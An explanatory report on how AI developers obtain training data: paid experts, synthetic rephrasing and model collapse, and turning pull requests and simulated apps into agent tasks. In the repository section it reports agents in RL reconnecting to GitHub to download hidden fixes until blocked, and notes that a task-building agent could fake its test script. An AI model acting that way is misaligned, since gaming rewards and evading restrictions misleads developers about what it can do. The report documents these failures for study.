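Barber and Denain conclude from their 18 respondents that the main operational bottleneck is making more tasks without lowering quality. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard" compared with managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a smaller AI developer asked how anyone could be sure that contractors weren't using language models.

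Model-written submissions are a problem because the developer is paying for knowledge its model lacks. A chatbot's memo on a lease may look competent enough to pass a quick review but contain nothing new. Chatbot use also makes it less informative to have a second lawyer solve the same task without seeing the first lawyer's answer, because two lawyers who consult the same chatbot will probably agree.

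Tight deadlines encourage workers to use chatbots for their tasks. Dzieza describes a retail expert whose job was to write requests that models would fail. The target time fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. The expert turned off the vendor's monitoring software, asked two chatbots how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another make the result sound more human. Other workers stopped the clock and kept working unpaid to stay within the target. If many people work off the clock, the vendor's records understate how long good work takes, and the next target is likely to be even less realistic.

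The pressure starts with how developers order data. A developer pauses a project while it tests the first batch, then often asks for something slightly different. If the new instructions make each task slower than the vendor had estimated, the vendor cuts pay or shortens the target time. Several lawyers, designers and scientists also complained that inexperienced managers gave contradictory instructions, which expertise cannot correct. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building its own team for this work and already runs a private platform for contractors. They say OpenAI wants to rely less on vendors and avoid their margins, but having fewer intermediaries might also make instructions clearer.

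Working conditions are poor for many data workers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. It describes low pay, unpaid training, long waits for work and unclear standards of evaluation. Mercor's Instagram project for Meta ended abruptly in November 2025, although managers had told workers it would last at least until the end of the year. Mercor then invited them to do the same job for 24 per cent less. The company told Dzieza that such work is project-based and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. Interviews may also over-represent unhappy workers, and a few of Dzieza's interviewees earned a good living. Still, a vendor that repeatedly dismisses and replaces people loses the reviewers it has trained.

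Monitoring has also created legal risks. By April 2026, Mercor faced at least seven class actions after a data breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). In October, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints under European data protection law over Scale AI's Outlier platform, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports. Vendors monitor workers partly to show that a person did the work, so collecting less data would make cheating harder to detect.

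### Knowledge that is hard to collect

GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. Much professional work involves at least one of these.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't fully explain. An experienced lawyer may sense that a landlord would rather settle than sue, but a rubric can include only the signs the lawyer can name. Carefully specified tasks also remove the work of deciding what the client needs. OpenAI tested this by cutting its prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Developers can train this skill to some extent by writing deliberately vague tasks, but intuitions that experts can't put into words are harder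 to capture.

Confidential files are plentiful, but their owners rarely share them. Developers therefore hire people who have worked with such files, including former employees of Goldman Sachs and McKinsey. A former banker may explain how to value a company but may not hand over the bank's spreadsheets, and this limit is hard to enforce. TechCrunch found Mercor advertising for a start-up's co-founder or chief technology officer who could authorise access to a large production codebase. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, Mercor's chief executive acknowledged at a conference in late October 2025 that trade secrets could leak because contractors submit so much work. Files created for invented companies avoid the legal problem but contain only the complications that the team thought to include.

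Some work can't be judged until long after it is done. A lawyer might advise a shopkeeper to stop paying rent and negotiate, and nobody will know for months whether the landlord gives in or sues. An expert with two hours to grade that advice can check the law and the arithmetic, but can only guess whether the strategy will succeed. The same is true of hiring decisions, investments and many treatment plans. Recruiting more experts doesn't shorten the wait for new cases to resolve. Closed cases have known outcomes, but the files are usually confidential. Luck also affects each result, so a developer would need many similar cases to learn which advice was better.

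## Data written by models

Developers increasingly use models to write training data, partly because it is cheap. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that cost 6 cents per million tokens, compared with about $23,000 per million in the Anthropic book settlement. But a model can produce endless text without adding any information, so the value of synthetic data depends on where its information comes from.

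### Four methods and their sources of information

Rephrasing starts from an existing document, which a program splits into passages. A model rewrites each passage in a chosen style, and a filter removes broken output. The developer then mixes the new versions with the originals. A recipe page might become a set of questions and answers about pie crust. The model should take its facts from the source text and change only the wording. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) limited passages to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when rephrased. They also kept one original token for every rephrased one, so that the trained model could still handle typos and untidy prose.

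In distillation, the information comes from a stronger model, called the teacher. The developer collects requests, has the teacher answer them, discards the poor answers, and fine-tunes another model (the student) to imitate the rest. The student also picks up the teacher's mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that small students tend to invent facts and often fail on rare knowledge. Some developers use a similar method for pretraining, asking the teacher to write whole textbooks from a list of topics.

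In checked generation, a model writes a problem and attempts it many times. A checker, such as a set of software tests or a program that verifies proofs, tests each attempt, and the developer trains on the solutions that pass. If 5 per cent of attempts are right, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 per cent. The model could already produce a correct solution occasionally, and the checker adds the information about which attempts are correct. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites work in which failed attempts also made reasoning training more efficient, provided that each was labelled as wrong.

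In self-play, two copies of a model compete, the rules decide the winner, and training makes the winning moves more likely. The improved model then plays itself again, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, given only the rules. A language model can play a similar game in which one copy sets problems and another solves them, but something still has to check the answers, and few kinds of work have rules that can do that.

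Rephrasing can turn into distillation by accident. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, asked a model with about 1 billion parameters to turn web pages into questions and answers. Only 34.8 per cent of the results were faithful to the page, and 57.0 per cent contained wrong or unsupported answers. Much of the text came from the weak model's memory rather than the page. After reinforcement learning that rewarded faithfulness, among other qualities, 96.1 per cent of the results were faithful.

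### Experiments on rephrasing

Maini and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on C4, a noisy web corpus, with and without versions rephrased by a model of 7 billion parameters. Rephrasing made training about three times faster. A model with access to 85 billion tokens of C4 and their rephrased versions averaged 49.4 per cent on eight general tests, compared with 47.3 per cent for one with 170 billion tokens of C4 alone.

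*BeyondWeb* (DatologyAI, 2025), by a company that sells data curation, reports the largest speed-up for a bigger model. The company trained models with 8 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens. A model whose data was 40 per cent rephrased text needed 23.2 billion tokens to match one trained entirely on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. Some of this 7.7-fold speed-up came from the source text, because the company had rephrased carefully selected pages from a better corpus.

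A smaller test in *BeyondWeb* avoids this problem. Models with 1 billion parameters, trained for two passes over the same 10 billion high-quality tokens, averaged 45.5 per cent on 14 benchmarks. Rephrasing the text for the second pass raised the average to 49.2 per cent, while 20 billion tokens of unrepeated human text gave 46.2 per cent. *BeyondWeb* also compares textbooks that a large model wrote from its own knowledge with plain summaries of web pages. Both gave about 47 per cent, which suggests that the textbooks helped mainly by condensing information.

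For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than the baseline, which was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl. Rephrased text alone was no faster than the baseline. In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text settled at about 30 per cent.

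The style of rewriting also matters. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts rephrased and original text, then averaged their scores on 12 tests. Turning pages into mathematics problems gave 15.3 points, and turning them into tables gave 14.8. Simply rewording them in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.1, less than the 13.8 scored by a model trained on DCLM, a good web corpus.

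Qin and colleagues fitted their law to both repeated and paraphrased text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, mathematics, FAQs or tables. The table shows the most each method could add according to their fitted constants, in multiples of the original corpus.

| Model size, with 20 tokens per parameter | Repetition | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 11 | 18 |
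| 600 million parameters | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion parameters (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

At this ratio, paraphrasing was clearly better than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse for models above about 190 million. The last row implies that paraphrases are almost worthless for a model of ordinary size, which seems to contradict the other experiments.

### Why the results differ

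Much of the conflict comes from differences in the baselines. Maini, Kang and their colleagues compared rephrased text with noisy web pages, which a rewriting model also cleans up. They show that rewriting improves poor text. Qin and colleagues asked whether rewriting fairly clean text can make up for missing text.

Paraphrasing can also look better than it is when the baseline repeats the original data a badly chosen number of times. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, improved a 520-million-parameter model by cutting the number of repetitions from sixteen to eight. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeating some documents so that they made up a tenth of the training tokens wasted about a third of the compute in the worst case.

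Rephrasing can still beat well-tuned repetition when text is very scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, less than one token per parameter. They tuned the number of passes and the weight decay for the baseline, then added 32 rephrased versions of each document. This improved loss as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Splitting each document into pieces and inserting model-written explanations between them raised the figure to 1.80. The team measured loss on ordinary web text, so the gain didn't come from practising a test's format.

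Yu and Xiong worked with about two tokens per parameter. Their combination of rephrased, reformatted and original text was worth 5.2 times as much as repetition for a model with 400 million parameters, 3.7 times for 1.1 billion and 3.4 times for 2 billion. The advantage shrinks as models grow, but much more slowly than Qin and colleagues' law predicts.

The quality of the rephrasing model probably explains part of this gap. Yu and Xiong trained theirs to be faithful and to favour content the new model had not yet learned. Without that training, the 5.2-fold advantage fell to 2.1-fold. Qin and colleagues used a small model without such training, while Kim and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, which may have added knowledge of its own.

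A larger rephrasing model is not necessarily better. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote more useful text than one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further gain. Niklaus and colleagues found that variety mattered more than neatness. Of 10,000 mathematics problems written by Qwen3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, a model of the same size, gave complete solutions in only 68 per cent of a sample, yet models trained on its more varied output did better than those trained on Qwen3's.

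The share of synthetic text differs too. With 16 paraphrases of similar length for every original, about 94 per cent of the training text is model-written, far above the 30 per cent that worked best for Kang and colleagues. Niklaus and colleagues found that 60 to 80 per cent worked best, but they measured test scores instead of loss. Their table format raised the score on one reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points and lowered scores on common-sense tests, so part of the benefit was familiarity with the question format. Differences in measurement can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Qin and colleagues found that loss predicted test scores equally well for repetition and paraphrasing.

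The evidence supports rephrasing when the source text is messy or when the model has very little text for its size. For a large model with plenty of clean text, Qin and colleagues give reason for caution, though they did not test combining repetition with paraphrasing. None of these experiments compares faithful, varied paraphrases with well-tuned repetition in models with 7 billion parameters or more.

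### Model collapse

Synthetic data can also lose information when each model learns from the output of the one before. Suppose a collection of 100 recipes includes one for a rare dish. A model learns the collection and writes 100 recipes by picking at random from what it learned, and a second model learns only from those. The chance that the rare dish is missing from them is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. If it survives, it can still be lost in a later round, and the probability that it has vanished after ten rounds is about 84 per cent. Given enough rounds, copies of a single recipe would fill the whole collection.

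*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that successive models lose variety when they train on earlier models' output, a loss called model collapse. Rare cases tend to disappear first, so average performance can look good for a while.

If the developer instead keeps the original recipes and adds the new ones, the rare dish always has at least one copy. The first new batch makes up half of the collection, the second a third, and the third a quarter, so each has less influence than the last. The random drift that each batch adds, measured as variance, is proportional to the square of its share. Since 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to about 0.64, even an endless series of additions causes less drift than one full replacement, which has a share of 1.

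*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports experiments in which collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, fully replacing real data with synthetic data leads to collapse however large each sample is, while keeping even 1 per cent real data changes the outcome.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is less reassuring, arguing that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Kang and colleagues report that the theoretical research behind this claim found harm from a share as low as 1 per cent, while *Context Collapse* (2026) reports the figure as 0.1 per cent. Kang and colleagues object that this research relies on simplified mathematics and small experiments, including one that trained a model with 124 million parameters on children's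 stories.

In their own much larger experiments, rephrased text caused no such deterioration, but model-written textbooks often raised the loss, much as the theory predicts. This is probably because rephrasing keeps the variety of the source pages, whereas a textbook contains whatever one model tends to write about a topic. The experiments covered only one generation of training.

Yu and Xiong rewrote the same human documents in several rounds and found no collapse. When they grouped documents by topic, 99.2 per cent of their trained model's versions stayed in the same group as the original, compared with 42.2 per cent for the untrained model. The rewritten text was still slightly more predictable than human text. Every round started from the human originals, so the study did not test a chain of models learning from one another.

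The web resembles the safer case, because old snapshots remain available as new pages appear. Developers could still recreate the dangerous case by filtering out human pages and keeping those that read like chatbot answers. Separating human text from model-written text is also hard. *SynthSentry* points out that most remedies assume the developer controls the generation process, knows which model wrote the text or has labels, none of which is true of an ordinary web crawl.

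### The human-quality ceiling

Keeping human data preserves what people already know, but models will need better data to surpass people. Filtering web pages and paying experts both draw on existing human skill. Forethought calls the best data that developers can easily obtain this way the human-quality ceiling. A good student's solution falls below this ceiling. To get data above it, models have nobody to copy and must construct better examples themselves, which takes more work and compute.

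Forethought expects this to slow AI progress but not stop it, for three reasons. First, setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it, and reinforcement learning already produces some data above the ceiling. Second, a model can produce an unusually good demonstration by thinking for a long time, and the next model can learn from it to do work of that quality in less time. Third, losing human examples should make every later step harder by about the same amount, so progress can still accelerate.

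To illustrate the third reason, suppose three successive advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. If constructing better data multiplies the time for every advance by 1.5, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress is slower but still accelerates. But if the multiplier grows by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.4, every advance takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. The argument therefore depends on the multiplier staying roughly constant.

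Where solutions can be checked exactly, compute can plausibly replace human examples and become the tighter limit. If one attempt in 100 is right, a developer needs about 100 attempts for each correct solution, but every solution that passes the check is good. Harder problems therefore take more compute without making the data worse. AlphaZero went well beyond the best human players without studying any human games.

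The table compares an exact checker with an imperfect one that accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of wrong answers.

| Attempts that are right | Accepted answers that are right, exact checker | Accepted answers that are right, imperfect checker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 95% |
| 5% | 100% | 51% |
| 1% | 100% | 17% |

As problems get harder, wrong answers make up more of the training data, even if the checker's error rate stays just as small. Experts can catch many of these errors, but there may be no one who can once the problems exceed human ability, so the handicap could grow with each step. Real checkers of professional work probably make more errors than the one in this example, since OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval often didn't match experts' judgments.

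Longer thinking also helps less in these fields, because the model has to recognise which of its answers is better. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, models that revise their own text usually stop improving after a few rounds, and often fail to correct an error even after someone points it out.

Forethought is mainly concerned with AI research, where developers can run an experiment and measure the result. Its argument is fairly strong there, although judgments about which experiments are worth running take longer to check. Forethought also points out that when AI invents a new technique, later models have no human tutorials or code to learn from, so AI would have to write many varied examples. It would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the time that a rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research would take.

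Forethought points out that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small. This argument is reasonable for mathematics and code, but it hardly applies to work with slow or ambiguous results, such as advice on a lease.

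## Turning software repositories into training tasks

Software was the first professional work that developers could turn into thousands of training tasks. They can run code in a container that can be reset and check it with automatic tests. A project's repository, which stores its code and every past change, also records problems along with their solutions. For example, a user reports a bug, and a programmer submits a pull request that fixes it, often with a new test to detect the bug if it returns.

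### From a pull request to a task

Suppose someone reports that a calendar library rejects 29 February 2000. The programmer knew that century years are usually not leap years but forgot that those divisible by 400 are. A pull request corrects the rule and adds a test for the year 2000. The steps for turning this pull request into a task mostly follow the automatic pipeline for Python projects in *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025).

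1. Select the pull request. The project must have accepted it, and it must resolve a single reported issue, change between 1 and 15 files, and add or alter a test as well as other code. A program separates the new test from the corrected rule.
2. Rebuild the old state. The program takes the code as it stood just before the fix and puts it in a container.
3. Infer the installation steps. A language model reads files such as the project's README and writes a recipe with the Python version, the libraries to install and the command that runs the tests. If installation fails, the model reads the error log and revises the recipe.
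4. Run the tests twice, first on the old code and then on the corrected code. If the results are right, the program records the exact version of every library, because a later release could break the task.
5. Write the instruction. This is usually the original bug report. If there isn't one, developers can use the pull request's own description or have a model write a report.
6. Hide the solution. A copied repository may contain later versions of the code, including the fix, so the developer deletes them along with the link to the online original. In *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba, this was not enough. During RL, the agents learned to reconnect to GitHub and download the fixed code, until the team blocked commands that combined the repository's address with a download tool.

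The pipeline accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the fix, every failing test passes after it, and every test that passed before still passes. The last condition also helps catch errors in an agent's fix. For example, an agent might treat all century years as leap years, which would satisfy the new test but break an older one that checks that the library rejects 29 February 1900.

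Badertdinov and colleagues turned only 4.7 per cent of the pull requests they collected into tasks. They began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python repositories whose licences allow broad reuse. Their selection rules left about 153,400, and installation and testing reduced these to 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. Installation was a large obstacle, and the team found a working setup recipe for at least one task in only 31 per cent of repositories. An agent that could experiment inside the container sometimes did better but used far more computing, so the low yield partly reflects how much computing the team was willing to use.

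### Larger collections of real bugs

Better task-building agents have since raised the share of candidate pull requests that become working tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system Alibaba uses to mine pull requests for its Qwen models. The system filtered 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 down to about 1 million candidates, and its agent built working tasks from 75.9 per cent of them, compared with 14 per cent for Badertdinov and colleagues. Adding some pull requests that had no bug report brought the total to 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories in many programming languages.

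The agent can switch the code between its broken and fixed states and retry until its test script tells them apart. It can also write new tests when the old ones are hard to run, which helps explain the higher yield. But this freedom means the agent could write a script that just searches the source code for the corrected line, without running anything. A separate model inspects each script and rejects such shortcuts. In a trial on 320 pull requests, the agent succeeded with 85 per cent of those in Python but only 58 per cent of those in C and C++.

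To test the tasks, Chen and colleagues collected 500,000 successful attempts by a larger Qwen model and used them for mid-training. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3 per cent to over 61. In a separate RL experiment, a smaller model improved from about 32 to 42 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark in other programming languages. The team doesn't say what the tasks cost to build.

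*daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports its costs. The team processed 572,114 Python pull requests and obtained 45,320 working environments from about 12,800 repositories, a yield of 7.9 per cent. Construction took 64 machines about two weeks and cost $891,000, or roughly $20 per environment. The team then spent $576,000 on sampling attempts at the tasks and selecting those of suitable difficulty, which left about 9,000 environments. Together, the two stages cost about $163 for each environment kept.

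A model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning on successful attempts at these tasks, compared with 50.2 per cent when trained on tasks from SWE-rebench. For a model with 72 billion parameters, the difference was only 2.6 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the advantage to quality and diversity, but their collection was also more than twice as large.

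### Bugs made on purpose

Installation takes the most work, so it makes sense to get more than one task out of each working installation. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had an agent install the current version of 128 popular Python projects, with a person spending about eight minutes on each. They then used models and a program to break the code. Models planted errors in working functions and reversed old pull requests. They also rewrote functions from only the name and description, which sometimes introduced bugs by accident. The program made random edits, such as removing a loop. The team also combined bugs to make harder tasks.

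About half of the candidates broke at least one test that had previously passed, and the team kept those. This gave 50,137 tasks for $1,360, or less than 3 cents each. That total includes the cost of writing bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks. At the stated price of 2.54 cents per report, the rest would add about $1,000. Tasks from the same project share a container, so the collection needs 295 gigabytes of storage. The team estimates that a separate container for each task would have needed 50 to 150 terabytes.

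Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 successful attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8 to 40.2 per cent. To compare types of bug, they trained a smaller model on 507 attempts at each type. Reversed pull requests gave a score of 9.2 per cent, accidental bugs 8.8, random edits 8.6 and deliberately planted errors 5.7. The first three scores differ by less than the margin of error of about 1.7 points, so some artificial bugs can apparently teach a weak model about as much as real ones.

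That may not hold for stronger models. *SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that a trivial change, such as flipping a comparison, can pass every check and still teach very little. Most generated bugs also sit in a single function, whereas in a large system the symptom may appear far from the cause. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) models its bugs on past fixes to make them more realistic. In comparisons with SWE-smith, its two versions produced the more plausible bug 55.9 and 61.2 per cent of the time, only modestly better than an even split.

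Alibaba used both approaches for Qwen3-Coder-Next. It mined pull requests and also injected bugs into existing public environments, keeping the bugs that made tests fail and went away when the change was undone. This second approach added about 800,000 tasks.

Developers can also rewrite whole tasks. In *Envs-FORGE*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 100 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands in a terminal. Their system asked a language model for a harder, easier or different version of each task, depending on how often the current model solved it. Each version had a new instruction, files, solution, tests and container. The system needed 291 attempts to produce 100 tasks that passed the checks. It used about 28,800 tokens per accepted task, or 29 cents' worth at an assumed $10 per million tokens. A task passes if the model's solution satisfies tests written by the same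 model, which shows only that the solution and tests agree.

After RL on the 100 tasks, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 40.0 to 49.2 per cent on one version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and from 23.0 to 29.4 per cent on a later version. Simpler ways of rewriting the same tasks raised the scores to at most 46.8 and 27.3 per cent, so choosing the type of rewrite accounts for less than half of the gain.

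| Source and method | Starting material | Share that survived | Stated cost | SWE-bench Verified score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badertdinov and colleagues, mining | About 450,000 pull requests | 4.7% | None | 50.2%, as measured by Fu and colleagues |
| Chen and colleagues, mining | 33.3 million pull requests | 2.4% | None | Over 61%, from 50.3% |
| Fu and colleagues, mining | 572,114 pull requests | 7.9% | $891,000 | 62.4% |
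| Yang and colleagues, artificial bugs | 128 installed projects | 50.1% of bugs | $1,360 | 40.2%, from 6.8% |
| *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, injected bugs | Existing public environments | Not stated | None | 70.6 to 71.3% for the finished model, which also trained on mined tasks |
| Wu and colleagues, rewriting | 100 terminal tasks | 34% of attempts | 2.9 million tokens | 77.1%, from 73.4% |

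The scores come from different base models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In the fine-tuning and mid-training experiments, a stronger model wrote the successful attempts, so some of the gain is ordinary distillation from that model.

### Whether more environments keep helping

Fu and colleagues report a log-linear gain, meaning that the score rises by about the same number of points each time training doubles, with no sign of levelling off. Their fitted curves measure gains over training steps, not over the number of environments. The steps run from about 200 to 544, which is less than one and a half doublings, and the scores come from SWE-bench Verified alone. With 13,000 trajectories in batches of 128, one pass over the data takes about 100 steps, and the team trained for five passes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from repeated practice on the same tasks.

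Other experiments varied the number of environments directly. In *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), agents practised building whole repositories. Their score on NL2Repo, a benchmark of the same kind of work, rose from 23.8 per cent with no such environments to 36.5 per cent with 3,000 and 46.4 per cent with 5,577. The gain per thousand environments fell only slightly, from 4.2 points over the first 3,000 to 3.8 after that. *Agent-World* (2026) found an earlier slowdown for more general use of software tools. Average scores rose from 18.4 to 38.5 per cent as environments increased from none to 1,978, but each addition helped less after the first 500.

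The variety of repositories seems to matter more than the amount of training data. Yang and colleagues always trained on 700 trajectories, but drew them from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories. *POSEIDON* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety for agents that do scientific work.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts numbers on this for mathematics and coding. It fits the loss to

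L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

where D is the amount of one kind of data, L∞ is the loss that remains however much of it there is, and K and α are constants. For a model with 8 billion parameters, α was 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for trajectories. Doubling the environments therefore removes 25 per cent of the avoidable loss, compared with 16 per cent for doubling the tasks and 7 per cent for doubling the trajectories. If this holds for larger models, the hundredth bug in one repository is worth much less than the first bug in a new one, and cheap artificial bugs can't fully replace new code.

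Evidence on transfer to other work is weaker. Fu and colleagues' training raised scores by up to 12 points on mathematics tests and about 5 points on SciBench, a science test, but hardly changed MMLU scores. However, they compared the trained models with base models that had received no fine-tuning. Almost any good fine-tuning would probably help such a model answer test questions, so the comparison can't show that fixing bugs teaches mathematics.

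Even within coding, skills may depend on the agent framework, the software that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. The Qwen team found that training on attempts recorded in one framework helped only a little in others. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports better transfer. RL on 1,700 expert-written tasks improved a Kimi model on all six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points, including two that used frameworks it had not trained with. The largest gain was on very long tasks, but it meant solving five out of 20 instead of one. The results may differ because the Qwen models learned by imitating recorded attempts, whereas the Kimi model learned by trial and error. All six benchmarks still involve coding or command-line work.

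### What the acceptance rule misses

A task can satisfy the acceptance rule and still be faulty. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that careless construction lets in environments that never run the intended tests. Bug reports can also be vague because they were written for colleagues who already knew the project. Others give too much away. One in Fu and colleagues' collection names both the file and the text to change.

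Tests written for one fix often reject other correct fixes. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an example from an audit by OpenAI. A user had asked for type information to appear in diagrams, but the tests called a helper function, get_annotation, that was not in the bug report, so an agent could do everything the user wanted and still fail. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. These tasks were unusually hard, but even if the other 362 were perfect, about 16 per cent of the benchmark would be faulty. People had already screened the benchmark for clear instructions and fair tests, so automatically mined collections are probably worse.

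The opposite fault is also common, as *SWE-ABS* (2026) found when stronger tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed.

Automatic screening catches only some unclear bug reports and faulty tests. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to label both. Its clarity labels were correct in 79 per cent of cases, but always choosing the more common label would have been correct in 80 per cent. Its labels for faulty tests were correct in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for the same baseline. Removing tasks that a model never solves doesn't fix the problem either. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), 97 of 512 tasks still had tests liable to reject correct work after such a filter.

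A model trained on tasks from public code may also have seen the answers in pretraining. The Qwen team's mid-training data includes GitHub pull requests with their fixes, and its practice tasks come from the same public source. A model that has memorized a fix earns the reward without finding the bug. Artificial bugs don't fully avoid this, since the correct version of the broken function is usually public. Badertdinov and colleagues therefore keep collecting recent tasks for their benchmark, but each new model also has more recent training data.

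The acceptance rule also limits which skills the tasks can teach. Programmers spend much of their time reorganising code so that it does the same thing but is easier to change. No test fails before such work, so the rule excludes it. Limits on the number of files exclude most large redesigns, and a decision not to add a feature leaves no pull request to mine. *BeyondSWE* (2026) tests some broader tasks, such as moving a project to new versions of its libraries or building one from documentation. The best system, based on GPT-5.4, scored 56.65 on average, and no system built more than 2 of 50 repositories fully correctly from documentation. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which extends mining to 20 programming languages, proposes adding speed and memory use to the reward. That would account for some maintenance work, but it would not measure whether the code is well designed.

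### Why developers want private code

Private repositories avoid the problem of memorised answers, provided nobody has published the code. They may also contain kinds of software rarely found in public, such as a company's billing system with years of special cases. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring failed start-ups partly for their repositories. SimpleClosure, a company that winds up start-ups, now helps them license their source code, according to index.vn's *bankrupt startups sell slack messages and internal emails to train ai*, which cites Forbes.

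A buyer can mine a repository's pull requests for tasks, then create more by adding artificial bugs to the same installation. Chen and colleagues obtained about 15 tasks per repository from mining, and Yang and colleagues obtained about 390 from artificial bugs. At those rates, a start-up with 20 usable repositories would supply 300 mined tasks and nearly 8,000 artificial ones. The mined tasks would add little to the 24,667 from GitHub that DeepSeek used for its V3.2 model, so the price only makes sense if unfamiliar code is worth much more per task. The scaling results suggest that it is, but none compares private with public repositories. Start-ups also tend to write code in a hurry, and a repository with few tests would fail the acceptance rule even if its code were original.

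## Simulated applications and tools for agents

A code repository contains almost everything a training task needs, but most office work happens in programs that developers can't copy, such as an airline's booking site or a company's sales system. To train agents for this work, developers build imitations or find similar software they can run themselves.

An agent practicing on live applications would cancel real flights, and its attempts would start from different states because a booking site changes by the minute. Reinforcement learning also needs many attempts at once. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,024 copies of simulated applications at each training step, or about 98,000 attempts over all 96 steps. A live site would probably block that much automated traffic as a suspected attack.

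### A customer-records application

Suppose a developer wants an agent to look after the customer records of a firm that sells coffee machines to offices. The example below has the same parts as a task in Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar. Hugging Face's *Calendar Environment* describes these parts as a request, a file with the starting database, and database queries that check the result.

The database has two tables. The records are invented but must be consistent, so every deal belongs to a customer in the database.

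| Customer | Company | City | Account manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Harbour Dental | Leeds | Tom |
| 102 | Harbour Dental | Hull | Tom |
| 103 | Kestrel Print | Hull | Priya |

| Deal | Customer | Value | Status | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 101 | £1,200 | Open | Tom |
| 502 | 102 | £900 | Open | Tom |
| 503 | 102 | £3,400 | Won | Tom |
| 504 | 103 | £2,000 | Open | Priya |

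The agent can't open the database directly. It has four tools. Two look up customers and deals, and two change a customer's manager and a deal's credit. The developer could put web pages in front of the same database instead, and the agent would then work from screenshots.

The instruction is "Move Harbour Dental and its open deals from Tom to Priya." A second language model, called the simulated user, plays the sales director who made the request. In its private instructions, the director means the Hull office but will mention this only if asked. A successful attempt might go as follows.

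1. The agent searches for Harbour Dental and finds two offices.
2. It asks which one the director means, and the simulated user answers Hull.
3. It makes Priya the manager of customer 102.
4. It lists that customer's deals and finds that 502 is open and 503 is already won.
5. It credits deal 502 to Priya and reports that it has finished.

The verifier then checks three things in the final database. Customer 102 must have Priya as manager, deal 502 must be credited to Priya, and every other entry must be unchanged. The third check catches an agent that moves both offices, or that also credits Priya with Tom's completed sale.

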